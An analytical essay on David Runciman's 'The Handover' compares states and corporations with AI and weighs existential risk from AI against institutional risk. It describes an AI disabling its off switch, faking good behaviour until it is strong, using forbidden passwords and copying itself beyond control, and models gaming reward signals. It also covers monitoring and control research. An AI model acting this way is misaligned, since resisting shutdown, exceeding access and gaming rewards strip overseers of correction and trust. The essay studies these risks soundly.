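# David Runciman on AI existential risk and the dangers of states and corporations

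## What does Runciman mean by calling states and corporations artificial agents?

David Runciman is a British political theorist who headed the politics department at the University of Cambridge. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents, meaning that people made them and they can act in the world in their own right. AI systems are newer agents of the same kind. He uses the history of states and corporations to think about AI and about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry about AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014, concerns superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Runciman takes that possibility seriously, but he writes that if the world does end because someone blows it up or because consumption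 makes it uninhabitable, states and corporations will have done it.

AI researchers who share Bostrom's worry mostly talk about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Students of politics have long asked a related question about how to hold rulers and companies accountable, that is, how people can make a powerful agent explain itself, and how they can correct, punish or remove it. Runciman's comparison brings alignment and accountability together.

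Runciman came to AI through the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In 2000 he published one paper on what kind of person Hobbes's state is and another on whether the state is a corporation. He connected these ideas to machines in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (Runciman, 2017), a talk at a symposium held during a large machine-learning conference in California. Writing about the visit in the London Review of Books in January 2018, he called the corporation an "artificial thinking machine" that takes in information and produces decisions that do not reduce to what any individual put in. In an excerpt from his book *How Democracy Ends* (2018), which accompanies The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, he describes the state as a robot with no thoughts except those its human parts give it. Azhar (2020) interviewed him about the idea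 in *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, a January 2020 episode of the Exponential View podcast, and a year later Runciman taught a master's course on it. The course outline, the University of Cambridge's *States, Corporations, Robots* (2020), includes the question central to his later book, whether artificial agency can be separated from artificial intelligence.

*The Handover* has eight chapters. In the first three, Runciman asks how far states and corporations resemble thinking machines. He then discusses the tribes, churches and empires that came before the modern state, and the transformation that came with it. In the last three chapters, he asks what happens when states and corporations exist alongside AI.

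### From automaton to agent

Runciman begins with a management training exercise in which a team has to cross a carpet that stands for a river, using pieces of paper as islands. Nobody can step far enough alone, so the team must combine its strength and decide together how to cross. Other groups may have only one of these abilities. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids had collective strength but no say in anything, while a team of architects can decide jointly without lifting anything. The same distinction applies to machines. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. Runciman concludes that a group can act without having a mind, and the rest of his argument depends on this premise.

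He then turns to the opening of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes reasons that if life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside, then a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has a kind of artificial life. Likewise, the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. Human skill can go further and imitate a whole man by making the commonwealth or state, which is "but an Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the natural man it is built to protect. Hobbes called a self-moving machine an automaton; the word "robot" did not come into use until the 1920s.

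Runciman thinks the state is not a robot, because people can see and touch a robot. The giant made of tiny people on the frontispiece of *Leviathan* depicts something that never existed. He next suggests that the state is perhaps an algorithm, a way of organising information to produce certain results, like a recipe. A recipe can't be eaten, but it produces real food. Similarly, the state is intangible but produces safer and healthier people. Runciman never quite says what is wrong with this description before moving on to a bolder one.

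The historian of science George Dyson, in his early history of AI, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), read Hobbes's state as a distributed artificial organism, closer to the computer networks of the twenty-first century than to the self-contained machines of the twentieth. On this reading, the state is a thinking machine whose institutions combine the thoughts of many people much as a brain combines the work of its parts. Runciman likes the idea but rejects it because Hobbes nowhere credits the state with an intelligence of its own, any more than he thinks a watch can reason. Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than their members, and he had the English Civil War and the Thirty Years War as evidence.

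The state can act on a larger scale than its citizens can, which Runciman calls "superagency". He ties this to Hobbes's term "artificial person", an entity to which people attribute actions although it is not a human being. The word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, a mask. When an actor speaks through a mask, the audience attributes the words to the mask. For Runciman, the wearer and the mask together make up a creature that is neither of them alone. For example, a president who signs a treaty binds the United States, and the treaty still binds the country after the president leaves office.

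It follows that the machine exists to produce decisions, with no guarantee that they are right. Hobbes preferred monarchy even though he knew that inbred dynasties might put a fool on the throne. He thought a foolish ruler was better than endless violent conflict over who should rule, so he wanted a mechanism that would run whatever the quality of its human parts. In a later chapter, which Bryan Appleyard quotes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), Runciman takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet the hope that a well-run democracy might reach "genuine collective artificial intelligence", which the Leviathan never can. Some states might therefore acquire intelligence, but they don't need it to be agents.

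Runciman is less careful in conversation. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, from a discussion of the book with Lewis at a Cambridge festival in November 2023, he said that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot, that democracy is an algorithm and that the American state is the most powerful robot in the world. He also credited Hobbes with the phrase "decision-making machine", which is not in the opening passage of *Leviathan*. Blake Smith went further in his review of the book for the *Literary Review*, where he took its subject to be two "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation. The economist Glen Weyl, who was not discussing Runciman, went further still in a talk that Harvard reported in *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligence.

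If Weyl is right, people have centuries of practice at living with minds greater than their own. On the view in Runciman's book, they have practice only at living with greater power, so a machine that could outthink everyone would be new.

Because Runciman's definition leaves out intelligence, it needs another way to separate an agent that acts "in its own right" from a device such as a thermostat, which also acts. He mostly relies on the observation that the behaviour of states and corporations does not reduce to the choices of the people inside them. When Travis Kalanick left Uber, he wrote in the London Review of Books, the business went on without him. Some of the largest German companies of the nineteenth century, among them Siemens and Deutsche Bank, are still among the largest, though German society nearly destroyed itself in between. Runciman spoke to Lewis just after OpenAI's board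 had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he compared it to being fired by ChatGPT: however clever Altman was, a majority on a six-person board could remove him. But this example also counts against his point, because Altman was back within a week, so the people around the company could overrule it when enough of them wanted to.

Corporations are the same general sort of agent as states but have less power. Runciman told Lewis that even the largest lack an army and a currency, and when Facebook proposed a currency, the US Treasury stopped the plan. The East India Company, by contrast, fought wars and raised taxes until the British state nationalised it in 1858. Hobbes feared corporations and compared them to worms in the entrails of a natural man. In the excerpt that The Economist printed, Runciman agrees with him that only a strong state can keep them in check.

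### Why modern states and not Rome

Runciman thinks that modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with their own ancestors. Those ancestors were also artificial, and some were powerful and long-lived. The Catholic Church is a corporate body some two thousand years old. Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today and ruled much of the world it knew, but Runciman says that it was not a robot. The main difference he gives is that people can replicate modern states and corporations. Before the modern period, it was very hard to move a way of organising collective life from one place to another. Now there seems to be a blueprint. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, but both are prosperous, and Runciman infers that they must share some working design that does not depend on who the people are or where they live.

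The copying of this design is all or much of Runciman's explanation for what he calls the First Singularity. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a future moment when advances in machine technology change what it is to be human. Runciman thinks something comparable has already happened once, when modern states and corporations transformed human life, so he calls the transformation that AI may bring the Second Singularity. The first made the second possible, since states and corporations paid for the research and built the machines. He reminded Lewis that the internet began as an American military project.

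Runciman says in broad terms that economic growth, nearly stagnant for millennia, took off in the past two centuries, and that life expectancy more than doubled. The usual historical estimates support this. Average life expectancy worldwide was around thirty in 1800 and is above seventy today, and world income per head has grown more than tenfold since about 1820. Runciman claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, and he lists rival explanations, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. He is right to be cautious. He dates the start of the modern state to the seventeenth century, well over a hundred years before growth took off, so the state cannot have been enough by itself. He gave Lewis a more exact version, in which the trigger is usually a powerful state combined with powerful corporations. That fits the dates better, because he places the rise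 of the modern corporation in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Replicability is the weaker part of the argument. In *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, Eagleton (2023) pointed out that feudalism also spread over vast areas, and that the British and Bolivian states are hardly copies of one thing. Runciman's answer on Bolivia is that no two states are identical, and that the apparent ease of transplanting the model has led many people to underestimate the difficulty. Feudalism is harder for him to explain, and so is the Church, which set up the same parishes and dioceses on several continents. It may be safer to say that modern institutions can be copied faster and more easily than older ones, but that would make the difference between Rome and the United States one of degree, and Runciman wants a stronger distinction.

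### Who made them, and for whom

Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the *New Left Review*, has larger complaints about two words. The first is "artificial", which he says Runciman never properly defines, even though the book is about the artificiality of the state, and uses as if it meant "collective". Merion West's review of *The Handover* has a similar complaint about "robot" and "state".

On this point Eagleton overstates his case. The first chapter gives "made not born" as the traditional mark of an automaton, along with the account of masks and persons. Runciman also does not treat every group as artificial. Eagleton himself quotes him saying that crowds form and disperse naturally, like herds or rainstorms. But "made not born" is a thin definition, and Runciman moves quickly from "artificial" to the much stronger "inhuman". People also make choirs and family holiday plans, which nobody considers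 inhuman. Eagleton suspects that the stronger word has a political use, because if the state is inhuman by nature, then attempts to make it more answerable to the people, such as economic planning, must fail, and citizens can only learn to live with the distance. "Made not born" does not support that conclusion, since people can often remake what they have made. Runciman made a similar point to Lewis when he said that whether the modern state does good or ill depends on how people design it.

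The second word is "we", which appears in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. Runciman writes that the human parts of Hobbes's machine "join in willingly". Eagleton asks whether this "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonial rule, the West Africans whom the French state subjugated, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. He calls the process "a smash-and-grab".

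Runciman's introduction lists colonial exploitation, along with global wars and environmental damage, among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash, and his first chapter dwells on the migrant labourers who died building stadiums in Qatar. In those passages, though, he treats violence as something that happens when these machines go wrong, whereas colonised people had the machines imposed on them by violence. Hobbes allowed that a state could begin in conquest, and he counted submission out of fear as consent. That definition of consent makes it possible to keep the word "willingly", but leaves the word with little meaning.

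The colonial cases do less harm to the claim about agency. A state that rules by conquest is still an agent, and arguably a more frightening one. Eagleton challenges the claim more directly when he argues that the Leviathan was never independent, because it served a particular class by opening markets and securing cheap labour. If he is right, the people who gave the orders are the ones to fear, and talk of machines excuses them. Runciman's evidence for independence is that companies outlive their founders and offices outlast their holders, but this does not settle the matter, because a class can also outlive its members. To answer Eagleton, he would need cases in which a state or corporation kept doing something that hardly anyone with power over it still wanted.

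## How does Runciman answer the argument that superintelligent AI could end humanity?

Nick Bostrom fears that an AI could keep doing something nobody wants. Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set out his argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). It has three main steps.

He begins by arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A brilliant machine's only goal could therefore be to make paperclips. The New Yorker's review of *The Handover*, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, cites murderous sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not bring morality with it.

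Next, Bostrom argues that the same means are useful for very different goals. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do more of it if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Suppose a system expects to make a million paperclips if it stays on and none if someone switches it off, and it estimates a one in ten chance of being switched off. Disabling the switch would then raise its expected output by 100,000 paperclips, even though nobody gave it any instructions about switches.

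The last step in the argument is that people could not correct such a system once it was far more capable than they were. Testing it beforehand might not show whether it was safe, because a weak system with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

Critics can dispute the argument at several points. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true and such minds are possible, anyone's training methods might not produce one. The last step also depends on how quickly machines pull ahead. If they did so slowly, people might learn from smaller failures, but Bostrom expected the rise to be fast once it began.

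Bostrom also counts firms, academic communities and whole countries as collective intelligences, because they solve problems by dividing them among many minds. They do best when a problem splits into parts that people can work on at the same time and check separately. He considers better networks and organisations one possible route to superintelligence. But he defines a superintelligent collective as one that vastly outperforms every existing system across many fields, and he thought any present-day organisation would need enormous improvement to become one. Runciman agrees that states are not superintelligent but, unlike Bostrom, thinks they became capable of destroying the world without superintelligence.

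### What he grants and what he disputes

Runciman takes the fear of AI seriously. His introduction to *The Handover* mentions "the real risk of catastrophe", and he asks whether machines much smarter than people would still do what people tell them, or care about people at all. He expects them to lack a conscience "for now, and probably for ever", which fits Bostrom's first step. According to the New Yorker, he takes the second step seriously too, because a machine with a task to complete may well try to gain control in order to complete it.

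Reviewers disagree about how much this risk worries Runciman. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, reads him as warning that AI may soon direct itself and that people must constrain it while they can. The New Yorker's reviewer found his treatment of such scenarios perfunctory and thought they ranked low among his priorities.

Runciman's main complaint is that AI-safety thinkers "overestimate the worth of human intelligence" and therefore underestimate the obstacles it faces. This could mean two things.

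Runciman may be making a point about power, that being clever does not get anyone very far in a world of organisations. In his conversation with Lewis, he said that a person with a brilliant idea and no company "will not take over anything but your shed". He said that Jeff Bezos's idea of selling books by post was probably a hundred years old, and that Bezos's genius lay in building Amazon. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, advised Mark Zuckerberg to sell it for a billion dollars, and is rich because Zuckerberg overruled him.

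These examples show that good ideas are not enough, but they are poor evidence that a superintelligence would be weak. An intelligent agent can also be good at building companies, and Bostrom includes strategy and social manipulation among the skills a superintelligence might have. A machine as good at business as Bezos could set up companies and pay people to work for them. If organisations multiply the power of whoever acts through them, as Runciman believes, they would multiply the machine's power too.

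The complaint could also be about safety research. Clever people may discover how to make AI safe, but boards and governments will decide whether anyone uses the discovery. The New Yorker's reviewer reads the line roughly this way, as a charge that AI-safety thinkers overlook how badly people have already compromised their own decision-making. This reading is more natural, because the sentence is about human intelligence. But it doesn't answer Bostrom, because if Runciman is right about institutions, the outlook is worse than Bostrom's argument alone would suggest.

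### Four hazards in the same hands

Runciman told Lewis that people who study existential risk concentrate on four hazards: AI "killer robots", catastrophic climate change, "bioterror or error" and nuclear war. He said all four are in the hands of states and corporations. If one of them kills us, even the robots, he thinks it will be because people lost control of the political and economic machines that organise the world. In the book he goes through several science-fiction scenarios and concludes that "artificial persons gone wrong" are a bigger risk "by far" than rogue individuals, rogue technology or rogue monkeys.

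Runciman considers nuclear war the most neglected hazard. He points to the elaborate bureaucracy that the state has built to turn an order into launches, without which a president could not destroy cities. People tend to overlook it because they assume that a mad leader would start such a war. In the United States, only the president can give the order, and the officers below check that it is authentic but do not vote on whether it is wise. Runciman's advice is both to avoid electing the wrong president and to change the infrastructure.

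The apparatus can fail even when no leader is mad. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Runciman could fairly cite this case, because the danger came from the system. But a person inside the system also stopped it, which is harder to reconcile with the picture of a machine that runs regardless of what its human parts are like.

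His claim fits the other hazards less well. On climate, he cited an estimate that 100 corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions, but said he was not sure how accurate it was. The 2017 *Carbon Majors Report* traced 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil-fuel producers. States own several of the largest producers, and most of the emissions came from customers burning the fuel. Runciman thinks it would be easier to rewire those companies than to change everyone's habits. He may be right, but the customers would still need another source of energy. A small group with laboratory skills might also start a pandemic without direction from a state or company.

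### Cause, likelihood and priority

Runciman moves between three claims that need different evidence. He says that states and corporations would cause a final catastrophe and that they are more likely to cause one than rogue technology is, and he implies that they deserve attention first.

The claim about cause is the easiest to accept, since hardly anything happens on a world scale without states and companies. For the same reason, it cannot support the claim about likelihood. If every AI disaster also counts as an institutional disaster, it makes no sense to say that institutions are more dangerous than AI, just as it makes no sense to say that human error kills more people than car crashes.

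Runciman would need separate categories and an estimate for each to compare likelihoods, but he gives no figures. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are educated guesses, but their order is nearly the opposite of Runciman's. Part of the difference is that Ord would not count a nuclear war as an existential catastrophe if it killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild. Runciman's ranking is more plausible for disasters of that size than for human extinction.

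What deserves attention first also depends on what people can change and how quickly. Runciman has a good argument here that does not depend on his ranking. A government that became better at controlling dangerous technology could reduce all four risks together, even if AI were the most dangerous of them. But Smith suggests that people may have only about a generation to set limits on AI, and states have often taken longer than that to reform.

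### A rogue machine or a rogue corporation?

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on classification. Suppose a company's testers find that its new AI system sometimes uses passwords it was told to leave alone. A rival plans to launch in three weeks, so the board approves a quick fix and releases the system. The system then copies itself to rented computers around the world, nobody can shut it down, and catastrophe follows. The beginning of this story is no longer far-fetched, since Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, refers to recent revelations that advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

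Suppose, again for illustration, that over the next century the chance of a catastrophe like this is 6 in 100, the chance that a system escapes from a careful developer and does the same damage is 1 in 100, and the chance that states destroy the world by other means is 3 in 100. If the invented case counts as a rogue corporation, institutions account for nine tenths of the risk and machines for one tenth, so Runciman's ranking is true. If it counts as a rogue machine, institutions account for three tenths and machines for seven tenths, so his ranking is false, even though the total danger is the same.

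A more useful question is what would have prevented the catastrophe. If a careful company would have investigated the stolen passwords and held the system back, then the company's incentives were the main problem, and Runciman is right to focus on them. But the system might have behaved perfectly in every test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Ordinary prudence would not have been enough in that case, because a careful company would also have released the system, perhaps a few months later. Better institutions could still have helped by forbidding anyone to build it.

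The distinction does not hold at all in other scenarios. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an existential catastrophe in which no machine seizes power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, companies and governments face pressure to use fewer people, and competitors displace those that refuse. Companies that profit can then spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. Eventually, people may permanently lose their influence.

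Runciman could welcome this as an account of institutions gone wrong, but they go wrong because AI removes their need for people. The account therefore gives him no reason to consider institutions more dangerous than the technology.

### Is the likeness evidence?

The science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross compared corporations with AI before Runciman's book did. In a BuzzFeed essay of December 2017, Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's idea of a superintelligence that stops at nothing is unchecked capitalism in disguise, and that technology billionaires had imagined a devil that resembled themselves. In *Dude, You Broke the Future!* (2018), Stross called corporations "slow AI" and used their history to guess where computer-based AI might lead.

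The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018, in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of Chiang's comparison. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a superintelligence might pursue its own goal just as single-mindedly. He wrote that the people at Facebook know users value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He rejected the idea that the likeness makes fears of AI absurd, arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that they will never exist.

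Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, who they said was writing about the danger of capitalism. Either way, Alexander's reply came five years before *The Handover*, and its main point doesn't apply to Runciman, who never uses the comparison between AI and states or corporations to dismiss the risk from AI. If anything, he uses it to make the risk easier to believe. According to the New Yorker, he thinks anyone who finds the alignment problem preposterous hasn't been paying attention to states and corporations.

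However, Alexander's reasoning raises a problem for the ranking. States and corporations can resemble AI without being more dangerous than it. The resemblance may even suggest that AI is more dangerous, because if people struggle to control slow agents made of human beings, they will probably find it harder to control fast ones that are not. The New Yorker's reviewer makes the related point that we can at least try to reason with the people who run states, whereas an unaligned AI might be indifferent to any appeal.

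### From 2018 to 2023

Runciman's interest in existential risk goes back at least to *How Democracy Ends* (Runciman, 2018), which has chapters titled "Catastrophe!" and "Technological takeover!". He discussed nuclear weapons, environmental ruin and the numbing effects of totalitarian bureaucracy. He also took from Bostrom the worry that democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a disaster, even though the first one might be the last. He concluded that democracy cannot control existential risk.

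Parts of his later answer already appeared in the extract that The Economist printed, where he wrote that people have long lived in a world of "immensely powerful, unthinking machines", and that many worries about AI are centuries-old worries about corporations. But in an interview about the book with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he seemed more interested in bringing Bostrom's fears into politics than in ranking them. He said that existential-risk thinking was too remote from most of the public, and that a politician who could connect Bostrom's anxieties about superintelligence with *The Road*, Cormac McCarthy's novel about a ruined world, "owns the future".

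Runciman ranked artificial persons above rogue technology as a danger in 2023. When he wrote the book's introduction, the newest system he could describe was GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched that March. It could suggest a dinner from a photograph of a fridge.

### The disagreement in 2026

Some people with direct knowledge of AI now think that the machines themselves are an urgent danger. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, had said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Runciman could call this a corporate failure, because companies choose how to train their models. But even a company with the best intentions would need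 a way to reward the right behaviour.

A former British Defence Secretary writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that for much of his career he thought nuclear war was the greatest threat to humanity. He now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. He has moved away from Runciman's view of the hazards, though states would have to enforce a ban.

The evaluation group METR is less alarmed about the present. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This counts against the view that AI-safety researchers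 overrate intelligence, since it suggests that people are safe in large part because the models are limited. Another finding fits Runciman's argument better. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan come closest to Runciman in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They also call for institutional reform. If they are right, institutions hold back artificial intelligence as well as human intelligence, and there may be time to improve them.

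Their argument is more convincing about the spread of AI through the economy than about Bostrom's case. A hospital or a ministry can take years to adopt a new system, and that delay protects people from some of its mistakes. The delay gives much less protection against a system that has already escaped from a company and does not need anyone to adopt it.

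## Is aligning machines the same kind of problem as holding states and corporations to account?

People who fear superintelligence often picture a machine that nobody can switch off, that copies itself freely and that makes decisions nobody can explain. Runciman thinks people have lived with such machines for a long time. According to Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review of *The Handover*, Runciman describes states as machines without an off switch and corporations as machines that multiply beyond anyone's power to regulate them. Groups of people are already black boxes, in that outsiders can see what goes in and comes out but not what happens in between.

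### Off switches, copies and black boxes

Voters can remove a government, but the state carries on under the next one. Even when a state collapses, its machinery usually survives. When the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, four of the countries that replaced it had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because Bostrom's machine disables its off switch to protect its goal, whereas citizens keep the state running mainly because they need its police, courts and pensions. Similar dependence could also protect an AI system long before it was clever enough to resist, since a government might not dare to turn off a system that hospitals and banks relied on.

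Governments can close a corporation, but doing so can put thousands of people out of work. In 2002 a Texas jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the collapse of its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. American prosecutors have since often settled with large companies for fear of destroying them. Corporations can also multiply, since anyone can register a new company within days, and a large group may own hundreds of subsidiaries in different countries. But a new company can do little until someone hires staff for it, whereas a copy of an AI system can immediately do whatever the original could.

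Discussing black boxes with Lewis, Runciman said that everyone has left a meeting wondering how the decision was made, even though they were in the room. Lewis said that people would like Mark Zuckerberg to have a big dial marked racism that he turns up and down, because a villain is easier to understand than Facebook's systems. She also thought that Elon Musk had been turning such a dial since he bought Twitter, so some of these decisions are mysterious only to outsiders. A court can also demand a company's emails and question its directors under oath. Engineers can inspect every number inside an AI system and run the same decision a thousand times, which nobody can do with a board meeting, but they still can't reliably tell from those numbers what led to the decision.

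### Accountability without good intentions

Runciman writes that people built states and corporations to give themselves safer, healthier and happier lives. Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, replies that power shaped states and profit shaped corporations, and that nobody created a corporation for the purposes Runciman describes. That last claim is too sweeping, since many hospitals and mutual insurers are corporations. But he is right that many states and corporations never had the aims that the people under them would have chosen.

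If so, alignment and accountability are different tasks, because accountability limits the damage an agent can do if its goals are wrong. James Madison argued in 1788 that a constitution should set officials' ambitions against one another, because nobody could count on their virtue. The closest thing in AI safety is research on AI control, in which developers monitor and restrict a system on the assumption that it may be working against them.

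States and corporations became more accountable over several centuries. Elections remove rulers without a war. Courts make officials give reasons and can overturn their decisions. Boards can dismiss executives, regulators can inspect a business before it harms anyone, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. Reform often followed failure. The United States, for example, created its securities regulator in 1934, after the crash of 1929. Appleyard writes in Engelsberg Ideas that banks have repeatedly caused severe global crises, and that each time people survived and adjusted the system. Bostrom fears that a first failure with AI could leave nobody alive to make such adjustments.

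Runciman takes his account of the balance between people and the state from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that people are free only where state and society are both strong and neither dominates the other. Too strong a state leads to despotism, while too weak a one leaves people living with feuds or under customs they can't escape. Staying in the narrow corridor between the two takes constant effort, because society has to get better at controlling the state whenever the state gains new powers. Runciman also uses the idea to explain prosperity. In Eagleton's summary, too much state left too little freedom and enterprise, and too little state meant that public order broke down.

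Applied to AI, this suggests that no developer can make a system permanently safe, and that people would have to grow stronger as the machines did. But society gained its power over the state partly because rulers needed taxes, soldiers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues treat this need for people as an implicit check, separate from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. An AI system needs chips and electricity but not the public's labour, so a general strike might not affect it much. The owners of the data centres, most of them companies, have the most control over it.

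### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, make a technical case for the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). To control a worker perfectly, an employer would need a complete contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, would have to do the same. In practice nobody can write either. Designers can't foresee everything, covering every case costs too much, and some of what they care about is impossible to measure or to prove. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles collecting points without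 finishing the race.

Rewarding what is easy to measure can also worsen what is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test results, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car drive less considerately, because consideration is hard to score. Companies that chase quarterly profits can be criticised for the same reason, which is why the comparison appeals to someone like Runciman.

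A robot may cause damage that a human worker on the same terms would avoid. Suppose a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room encounters a vase in its path. It gets one point per box, and can move 11 boxes an hour by knocking the vase over but only 10 by going round. It will knock the vase over, even if the vase is worth 50 points to its owner. A human worker would go round, because courts and customs can hold her responsible for damage her contract doesn't mention. If she expects an even chance of having to pay for the vase, breaking it is worth 11 − (½ × 50) = −14 points to her, against 10 for going round. She may also fear for her reputation or feel ashamed.

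Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution to alignment will need a substitute for this outside support. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because the boxes might hold urgent medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred. They want systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They doubt that outside penalties would carry over easily to AI, so designers would have to build in something like the shame people learn as children.

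Language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from what people write, probably including that they should avoid the vase. That solves only part of the problem, because a system can learn a rule and still give it too little weight. Corporations have an advantage here. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company had reasons to care, which the software did not, because Google's employees, users and advertisers could all object.

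### Rewiring a company

OpenAI's internal structure looked well designed. A charity controlled the company, and the six directors' duty to the charity's mission of benefiting humanity came before any duty to investors. Four of them dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and Runciman said that Microsoft, a major investor, had one minute's warning. For him, the episode showed that a company's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in the machine or the brains of its staff.

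Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to put a decision into effect. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. An off switch has the same weakness if the people entitled to use it would lose too much by doing so, or don't know enough to tell when they should.

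Runciman attributed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to three directors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He said they feared that AI would kill everyone and thought Altman was too interested in money. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety or finances, had caused the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

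In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the formal right to appoint and remove the directors. But nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, and the new structure gave little reason to think the charity could win a fight like the one in 2023.

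Runciman's other example is the 100 companies he would rewire to cut carbon emissions. The *Carbon Majors Report*, the likely source of his 70 per cent figure, left farming and deforestation out of its total, so the companies' share of all emissions is smaller. The largest of the 100 "producers" was China's entire coal industry, with 14 per cent of the world's industrial emissions since 1988. State-controlled Saudi Aramco and Gazprom came next. ExxonMobil's share was about 2 per cent.

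Rewiring the biggest entries would therefore mean changing the policies of China, Saudi Arabia and Russia. If ExxonMobil alone stopped producing oil, other companies would probably supply much of what its customers wanted. A tax or limit covering every producer would work better, and Runciman agreed in the conversation with Lewis that the change would take taxation. An AI company that delays a release for safety faces a similar problem if its customers switch to a less careful rival. But AI is easier to rewire in one respect, because a developer can retrain a model and test it thousands of times before releasing it, and nobody can test a redesigned oil company that way.

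Other people would change who owns these companies and what the state is for. In September 2023 the political theorist Lea Ypi joined Runciman on his podcast, Past Present Future, to discuss whether anyone can change or control the state and whether it can be anything other than capitalist. Ypi is a critic of capitalism, and her work supports the objection that present institutions are not the only possible ones. If so, the failures of today's states and companies may come from their particular form, which would make them weaker evidence about artificial agents in general. Runciman in effect answers this objection in a passage that Eagleton quotes, "We get to choose between an imperfect state or no state at all." This answer is incomplete, because some imperfect states are much better than others, and people chose many of the differences. OpenAI's experience gives Runciman some support, since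 the company gave way to ordinary commercial pressure despite its unusual constitution. But one company in a capitalist economy is weak evidence of what a different economy could do.

### The people inside the machine

Lewis-Kraus objects that people run states, and that others can appeal to those people. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, faced a growing crowd without clear orders and opened the gate. Most officials in most crises do as they are told, but governments know that some may not, and this limits what they can order.

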